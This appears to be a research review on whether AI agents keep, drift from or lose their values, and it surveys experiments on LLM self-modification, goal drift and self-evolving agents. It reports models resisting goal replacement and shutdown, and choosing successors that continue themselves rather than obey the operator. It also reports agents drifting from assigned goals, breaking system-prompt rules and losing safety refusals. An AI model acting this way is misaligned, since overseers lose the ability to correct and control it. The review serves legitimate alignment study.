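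The first commenter did accept deleting a value that the others always outweigh. Suppose saving the reef always lowers the mapping score by at least 12 points. Saving the reef is worth only 10 points, so it never changes the decision, and the station can save processing by dropping that value. If the loss is sometimes only 8 points, the station should keep a clause about the reef that it checks only in those cases.

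However, the station should be careful about pruning values one at a time. The reef is worth 10 points and the seagrass 6, so neither alone justifies giving up 12 points. If a single action would save both while giving up 12 points, their combined 16 points would justify it, but a station that had pruned both values would let the reef and the seagrass die.

### When an agent has no preference either way

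An agent may also have no fixed rate of exchange between two values. Suppose the engineers specified only that a living reef is worth between 5 and 15 mapping points, and the station prefers one plan to another only if the first is better at every rate in that range. It will give up 4 points to save the reef but not 16. If saving the reef takes 10 points, it ranks neither plan above the other. If the station were indifferent, adding one mapping point to either plan would make it prefer that plan, but here it would still rank neither above the other. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete.

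Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent like this has a reason to modify itself until its preferences are complete. They compare the agent to two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John gives pepperoni 3 points, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. David gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one of them will always veto a change between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

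Suppose John and David are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they refuse either offer, and John expects 1.5 points and David 2. If John gives up his veto over the first swap and David gives up his over the second, John expects 2 points and David 2.5.

The contract needs adjusting if one offer is more common. If pepperoni is offered 80% of the time, the same contract lowers David's expected score from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell would therefore have the two draw lots when they sign, with a 25% chance that David gives up his veto. The overall chance of anchovy then stays at 80%, while the 20% chance of mushroom becomes a 20% chance of pepperoni. Both expected scores rise by 0.2 points.

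This argument does not favour deletion at the station, where one committee member represents the map and another represents the reef. A contract that removed the reef member's influence would fail the requirement that each member do at least as well in expectation. But the reef member would lose its veto, and might lose many later decisions once the lots are drawn.

The result also requires that both members agree about how likely each offer is and that the contract binds them. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency and suggest that a designer, evolution or training might fill the far-sighted role by setting a short-sighted agent's preferences.

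In the comments, Thornley replied that an agent that looks ahead can avoid waste without completing its preferences. Suppose the station has plan A, which yields 80 mapping points and a dead reef. It can swap A for B, which yields 70 points and a living reef, and then B for A+, which yields 81 points and a dead reef. If it accepts only plans it strictly prefers, it will keep A, even though it could have reached A+. Thornley's rule is to reject any sequence of trades if another is at least as good at every rate and better at some, and to choose freely among the rest. Under this rule, the station swaps A for B and either stops there or goes on to A+, without having to decide what the reef is worth.

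Wentworth objected that an agent can look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley answered by treating an uncertain trade as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance that the station will then be offered A+, and it would accept, giving up A brings an even chance of A+ or B. With the reef at 5 points, this gamble is worth 78, against 80 for A, and with the reef at 15 it is worth 83. The station has no preference between the gamble and A, so it may keep A.

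Another commenter thought keeping A was still a mistake, since giving it up might lead to something better and could not lead to anything the station ranks below A. Thornley replied that a general rule against such choices would itself produce circular preferences. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends a different rule, which compares the chances of getting preferred outcomes. That rule also seems to permit keeping A, because the gamble has a 50% chance of yielding B, which the station does not prefer to A.

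In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proves that an agent following a similar rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, including under uncertainty. The rule lets the agent choose any currently acceptable plan that was not worse, at an earlier point, than another currently acceptable plan. Petersen assumes that the agent has precise probabilities and that its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Some of the proofs also require its preferences to stay the same over time.

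A further worry is that such an agent will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Sami Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water and sets off towards one of them at random. We can soon predict from its direction where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred that option. For agents that meet options they had not foreseen, he proves a limit on how complete their preferences can come to look. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two within a group but none across groups. If there are three groups, its choice among at least three options will always remain arbitrary. The proof doesn't cover chance events. A commenter objected that the rule only moves the completion to the start, because the agent still picks a plan then and afterwards behaves as if its preferences were complete.

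An arbitrary choice of plan can harm the reef as much as a settled preference can. If the station happens to choose a plan that starves the reef, the reef will die, even though what the station wants has not changed. A station that has kept its preferences incomplete might still favour the next reef when it chooses another plan.

Thornley also concedes that goal preservation does not protect the lack of a preference. If the station settles on a rate, its later choices will all be ones its present preferences allow, so it has no reason to object. It could lower the reef's value to 5 points, the bottom of its range, without any loss by its own standards. It could not go below 5, because it would then let the reef die for gains that it now considers too small. If the engineers had left the rate entirely open, the station could move to lexical priority for mapping, but it would still have a reason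 to keep valuing the reef as a tie-breaker rather than delete that value.

### Reasoning about what a goal requires

So far the station has known its values and only had to make them consistent. Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a machine with a complex final goal would first have to work out what the goal is, because no designer could specify every detail. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible would have to work out whether staples count as paperclips, whether a clip 20 nanometres long does, and whether anything does once there is no paper left to clip.

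Steve Petersen argues that a machine can learn a final goal by using coherence as its standard, meaning how well all its beliefs and aims fit together. Such learning can seem impossible because if the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard was its real goal all along, and if it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that coherence can guide the machine's reasoning without being a goal itself. But this kind of reasoning leaves every belief and aim open to revision, so even a final value can change.

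Petersen does not think coherence alone would make a machine ethical, since he grants that a ruler who wanted as much suffering as possible might be perfectly coherent. He also argues that a machine expects its later versions to carry on its goals, so it should see itself as carrying on the goals of its predecessors, including its designers. And because software can copy and divide itself, the machine will find no sharp line between its own goals and those of others. It would then try to reconcile everybody's goals, so a machine designed to make paperclips would make ones that people could use. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He makes an exception for machines with goals simple enough to specify in advance.

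This kind of reasoning could preserve a lesser value. If the station examines why its engineers wanted a map, it may find that they hoped to protect marine life. A weight of 10 for the reef would then fit badly with everything else they asked for, and the station might infer that they meant to type 50.

It could also count against the reef. Petersen notes that a machine balancing many reward signals will sometimes neglect one to satisfy more of the others. Suppose the station gives a strength to each link between its aims and beliefs. The reef conflicts with a fast survey at strength 2 and is supported by the engineers' notes at strength 1, so dropping it gives the better fit. If the station also counts the wishes of local divers who love the reef, at strength 2, total support rises to 3 and keeping the reef fits better. A value is most likely to be dropped when it has few connections to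 the rest, like the one left over in Ngo's example, but a value with a small weight may be safe if many other aims support it.

In the reef example, the argument is weakest where it moves from the designers' goals to the machine's own. That step works for a station whose goal is to give the reef whatever weight its designers intended, but if the station's utility function already sets that weight at 10 points, there is nothing left to infer from the designers' goals.

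## What experiments on AI systems show about keeping and losing values

No experiment yet seems to show an AI system deliberately deleting a final value because it ranked that value low. In many experiments, however, a system stopped acting on a value after a change made for another purpose.

Interpreting these results depends on whether the agent or an outside process selected the change. If the undersea station compares its options and removes the reef from its utility function, it has made a choice, and the goal-preservation argument applies. Suppose instead that engineers build a thousand altered stations, test them on mapping alone, and keep the best one, which happens to ignore reefs. No station chose to give up the reef. The engineers' test, like neural network training, is an outer optimisation process, which shapes agents by its own criterion and has nothing in it to protect what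 that criterion leaves out.

### How far a language model fits the theory

Most recent experiments use large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). These predictions depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, the text it is currently working from. The context often begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a program that carries out the actions the model writes and stores notes for it.

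Such an agent has no utility function that anyone can directly read or edit. Its goals depend on its parameters, prompt and notes, which can conflict. If the agent deletes a sentence about honesty from its prompt, it may still be honest because of its training. It may also ignore that sentence even if the sentence stays in the prompt.

Theorem 16 describes an agent that foresees what a modification will do and chooses the best action according to one fixed utility function. A language model may roughly predict how a new sentence in its prompt will affect it, but it cannot inspect its parameters to foresee what a modification will do, and a small change of wording can alter which goal it pursues. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, therefore make no claims about what goes on inside a model. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a complex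 system as a rational agent with goals when this leads to useful predictions. The experiments below test such predictions, some of which fail.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In the experiment that most closely matches the theory, models edited their own system prompts. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty prompt and tools for drafting a new one, trying it out in test conversations, and then adopting it or declaring that no further change was needed. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. Stroganov either gave the model no goal, asked it to make itself happier, or asked it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Each model went through each condition three times, for a total of 54 runs of up to 20 revisions each. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 revisions.

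The two Claude models declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few revisions. GPT-4o did so in one of nine. But all six models kept writing that they valued honesty, clarity and curiosity, in changing wording, even in the run with 101 revisions. In the runs without an assigned goal, words for helpfulness appeared on average in 91% of a run's prompts, words for curiosity in 67%, and words for honesty in 63%. These figures are upper limits, because the search also counted matching letters inside unrelated words.

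Some models added lesser values instead of cutting them. In one run, Grok-4 was told to improve itself and expanded a 78-word sentence into a 212-word list of things to promote. In another, one revision did nothing but add "health literacy", which Grok-4 described as a genuine step forward. This is weak evidence that a model would keep its lesser values under pressure, because the experiment did not penalise long prompts (c in the storage-cost condition was close to zero) or offer the models anything for dropping a value. The theory also predicts that models would have no reason to delete a value under these conditions.

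The models came closest to deleting a value when they were instructed to be happier. In eight of those 18 runs, the final prompt no longer mentioned a user and dealt only with the model's own state. Every final prompt from the runs without an assigned goal described a user in some role, such as a partner or a person with needs. Concern for the user therefore sometimes disappeared from the text when the experimenter supplied a new main goal. It may not have disappeared from the models' conduct, since Stroganov measured what the prompts said, and a model with no prompt of its own still behaves like the assistant its developers trained.

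Stroganov also checked whether the revisions in the improvement condition were improvements by the standard of the version that made them. The goal-preservation argument depends on this comparison. For a sample of revisions, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The same model, under the old prompt, then judged the answers without being told which prompt had produced which. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when their order was reversed. The sample left out Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer available.

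| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o's revisions were harmless in the sense of Theorem 16, but useless. GPT-5.1 adopted versions it judged worse more often than versions it judged better, which a realistic agent starting from an optimal policy would never do. It tested its candidates lightly, averaging 2.7 conversations per revision across all its runs, against 14.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. None of the models considered that chance might have affected a test result. The table concerns answer quality rather than values, but it shows one way values could drift. A model that cannot tell whether its last revision made things worse could also fail to notice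 that it had lost something it cared about.

### Whether models protect their goals from others

Language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values even when no prompt tells them to. Arike and colleagues credit this finding to Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), whose best-known example involves Claude 3 Opus. The finding supports the basic prediction of the goal-preservation argument, but it does not show whether a model would try as hard to protect a value it ranks below others.

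Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that a model's resistance to change depends partly on what it has been trained to identify as. They fine-tuned (further trained) five models with publicly available parameters, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,200 short dialogues about the model's identity. One version of each model learned that "I" refers to its parameters, another that it refers to one running process, and others that it refers to a family of models, a goal, or a set of preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then asked each version to approve or decline various changes, and compared its answers with those of the original model.

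In one scenario, a maintainer proposes to replace the model's standing goal. Versions that identified with their goal declined this 8 percentage points more often than the original models. Versions that identified with their preferences declined new preferences 24 points more often. Those that identified with their parameters declined proposals to end them 45 points more often, and those that identified with their running process declined proposals to end it 52 points more often. Versions that identified with their family became less likely to decline a new goal or new preferences, by between 17 and 35 points.

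This fits the theory poorly, because an agent with a final goal should object to losing it whether it takes itself to be a file, a family or a goal. One explanation is that the objective was never one of the model's final values. The model is told only that it checks records and has a standing objective, so it may treat the objective as an assignment that the operator can change. The averages are also uncertain because they count only clear decisions, and the original gpt-oss-120b gave one about the new objective in only 9 of 64 answers.

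Another result fits Bostrom's claim that a software agent can lose one copy without giving up its goals if others share them. Hao and Ho asked the models to approve their own shutdown, with an identical deployment taking over the work. The goal versions approved in 95% of their decisions and the original models in 47%. When the replacement was an unrelated system with a different objective, the goal versions approved in only 52%.

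Models may soon face real decisions of this sort, because they increasingly help build their own successors. According to Hao and Ho, models generate training data, evaluate model versions and steer training runs.

Hao and Ho asked what models would do with this influence. In one hypothetical case, a model has developed its successor and must choose whether the successor will follow the operator, serve the model, or be a continuation of the model. The original models chose the operator 96% of the time. The versions that identified with their goal chose a continuation of themselves in 44% of answers, and those that identified with their preferences did so in 43%. In a second case, where no backup of the old model would survive, the original models gave the successor their own preferences in 98% of answers, so they had some tendency to pass on their preferences even before the extra training.

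In all of these experiments, the models choose from a short list of options in imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The scenarios also replace an entire goal or set of preferences. None of them lets a model keep its main value and give up a lesser one for some benefit, a choice that would test deletion directly.

Values can also survive when the model does nothing to protect them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measures two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. It classes power and tradition as deeply rooted in both models, and argues that partial fine-tuning cannot change some values, so a developer would have to repeat the original training to change them. Such a value would persist because of how training stored it, so a model whose value survives retraining has not necessarily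 resisted the change.

### Goals that weaken during long tasks

A model can also stop pursuing a goal while its parameters and instructions stay the same. Arike and colleagues studied this in a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, they instructed an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. The agent then traded for up to 30 simulated quarters while receiving news reports and emails that pressured it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition.

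They measured drift against a baseline in which the same agent had the same goal but faced no pressure. If the agent invested 80% of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the drift score was 0.20. With a prompt that only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other goal completely, reduced drift significantly in every case.

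So the agents drifted from their main goal towards one that their instructions had left out or told them to ignore. Arike and colleagues found that messages influenced the agents most when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers commonly train models to show. An email about pensioners who depended on the fund's returns influenced an agent more than a blunt demand did. A prompt can therefore rank a value last while the training behind that value still affects what the agent does.

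A second experiment tested whether an agent that pursued profit as a means would come to treat it as a goal in itself. The agent had to pursue profit for a while so that it could reduce emissions later, then switch back. Agents drifted more when the first phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which had a first phase of 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell stocks they had bought in the first phase more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. In the same way, the station might stop sending power to a temporary project but fail to dismantle it.

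Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, drift mostly fell, so the distance between the instructions and the decision did not explain it. When they filled the first phase with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

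Newer models are better at keeping an assigned goal, but they often fail to return to it when they take over from a model that has drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an even more explicit prompt and models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for all 30 quarters, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model continue from a record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further away from it.

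In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 quarters, then had ten quarters in which it should have switched to profit. Of the models that took over from there, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the profit goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old low-emission stocks. Recovery was easier in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably there after taking over under pressure. Menon and colleagues think recovery was easier mainly because sorting a queue offers fewer possible actions than running a fund.

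These results bear on the theory's account of drift. They resemble starvation only in that the goal remains in the prompt while the budget goes elsewhere. A starving station withholds energy because doing so yields higher utility under its own utility function, whereas these agents had been instructed to spend the money on the assigned goal. The experiments also differ from the formal model of nearly rational agents, in which an agent accepts a slightly worse successor, because here a capable successor received a record of poor behaviour and continued that behaviour.

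Which value an agent gives up can depend on the model as well as on its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents on conflicts between security and convenience or efficiency, and between privacy and utility. The agents broke rules in their system prompts more often over time when messages in their environment appealed to a safety-related value. GPT-5 mini moved most strongly towards such values, while Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy. If a station behaved like GPT-5 mini, it might shift energy from the map to the reef, even though its instructions ranked the map first.

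### Agents that evolve towards a score

The strongest evidence that an AI system can lose a value comes from agents that change under pressure to score well. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical variant that instead tests each change on a set of programming problems. A coding agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet studies its own test results, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new agent joins an archive if it still works and can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be chosen as parents of the next versions.

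After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two comparison systems, one in which the agent doing the rewriting never improved and one without an archive, made less progress. The language model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so the gains came from changes such as better editing tools and several attempts at each problem.

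The agents proposed the changes, but they could not alter the tests or the rule for choosing parents. An outer process that rewarded only programming therefore determined which changes survived. Zhang and colleagues watched for harmful behaviour and found none. They warn that if the tests leave out a property such as safety, repeated self-modification could make a fault worse over generations. They suggest adding safety to the criteria so that the process would favour it too.

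Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how safety changed in several systems that improve themselves at other tasks. In one experiment, an agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software repairs for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use. In another, a search procedure spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps an agent using Qwen2.5-72B used to solve ordinary programming problems. Before and after each change, the researchers asked the agent to write harmful code. They then tried to restore safety by adding a short instruction, telling the first agent to treat its notes only as references and the second to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

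| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Stored strategies | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Order of steps | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Order of steps | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In both cases, the extra instruction recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

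Refusing harmful requests was not rewarded in either process, and refusals fell sharply in both, but neither agent decided that refusing was a lesser value and gave it up. The first agent's parameters did not change, and the same model without the notes still refused 99.4% of the requests, so the disposition to refuse was intact and the notes suppressed it. In the second case, the search arrived at a procedure that produces three answers and picks one. Shao and colleagues found that it tended to pick the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could mean the more harmful one. This is selection, although it acted on procedures and not on agents with different values.

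Training a model on tasks it sets itself can also change its parameters. Shao and colleagues compared several such models with the versions they started from, and safety declined in all of them, even though the new training data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in the two models they followed through 200 training steps. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained on its own tasks. A loss in the parameters may therefore be harder to undo than one caused by stored notes.

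However, notes can also do sudden damage. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. It mistook those ratings for success itself and no longer behaved safely.

Shao and colleagues also report that agents created or reused tools in unsafe ways in 65.5% of test cases. This figure does not show a loss of values, because there is no earlier measurement to compare it with. Even the comparisons in the table leave some doubt about causes. *SEABench* (2026) argues that work of this kind shows evolved agents to be less safe overall but does not trace particular failures to particular changes, so some failures could be due to chance or another cause. It proposes a benchmark that does trace them. For the stored strategies, a useful control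 would be irrelevant notes of the same length, like the repeated token in the investment experiment, to separate the effect of what the agent learned from the effect of a longer context.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that safety fell consistently in agents that learned from experience on the web and in simulated physical settings, over as many as 800 steps, even when the experience itself was harmless. Adding examples of refusals to that experience reduced unsafe behaviour, but it also made the agents refuse requests they should have accepted. A designer who adds a neglected value to the learning process therefore still has to decide how much weight to give it.

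The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains the pattern by arguing that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". It gives the removal of safety filters as one example, and cites evidence that safety training lowers performance on reasoning tasks. It calculates that a loss of 1% per generation would compound to about 40% after 50 generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61. The 1% rate is illustrative, not measured, like the 1% handicap of the reef-keeping stations.

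The explanation does not fit every case. Refusing harmful requests doesn't lower an agent's score on a set of ordinary programming problems, because none of them calls for a refusal. Versions of the agent that refused less therefore had no advantage in the search that rearranged its steps, but refusals still fell. An outer process can remove a value that doesn't lower the score, because a change that raises the score happens to damage that value. If storing the station's reef clause took few resources, that would protect it from deliberate deletion, but engineers who tested only the station's maps could still remove it by accident.

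It may become harder to distinguish an agent's choices from the process around it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. If such a system accidentally lost its concern for something, it could then write a procedure that no longer checked for that concern.
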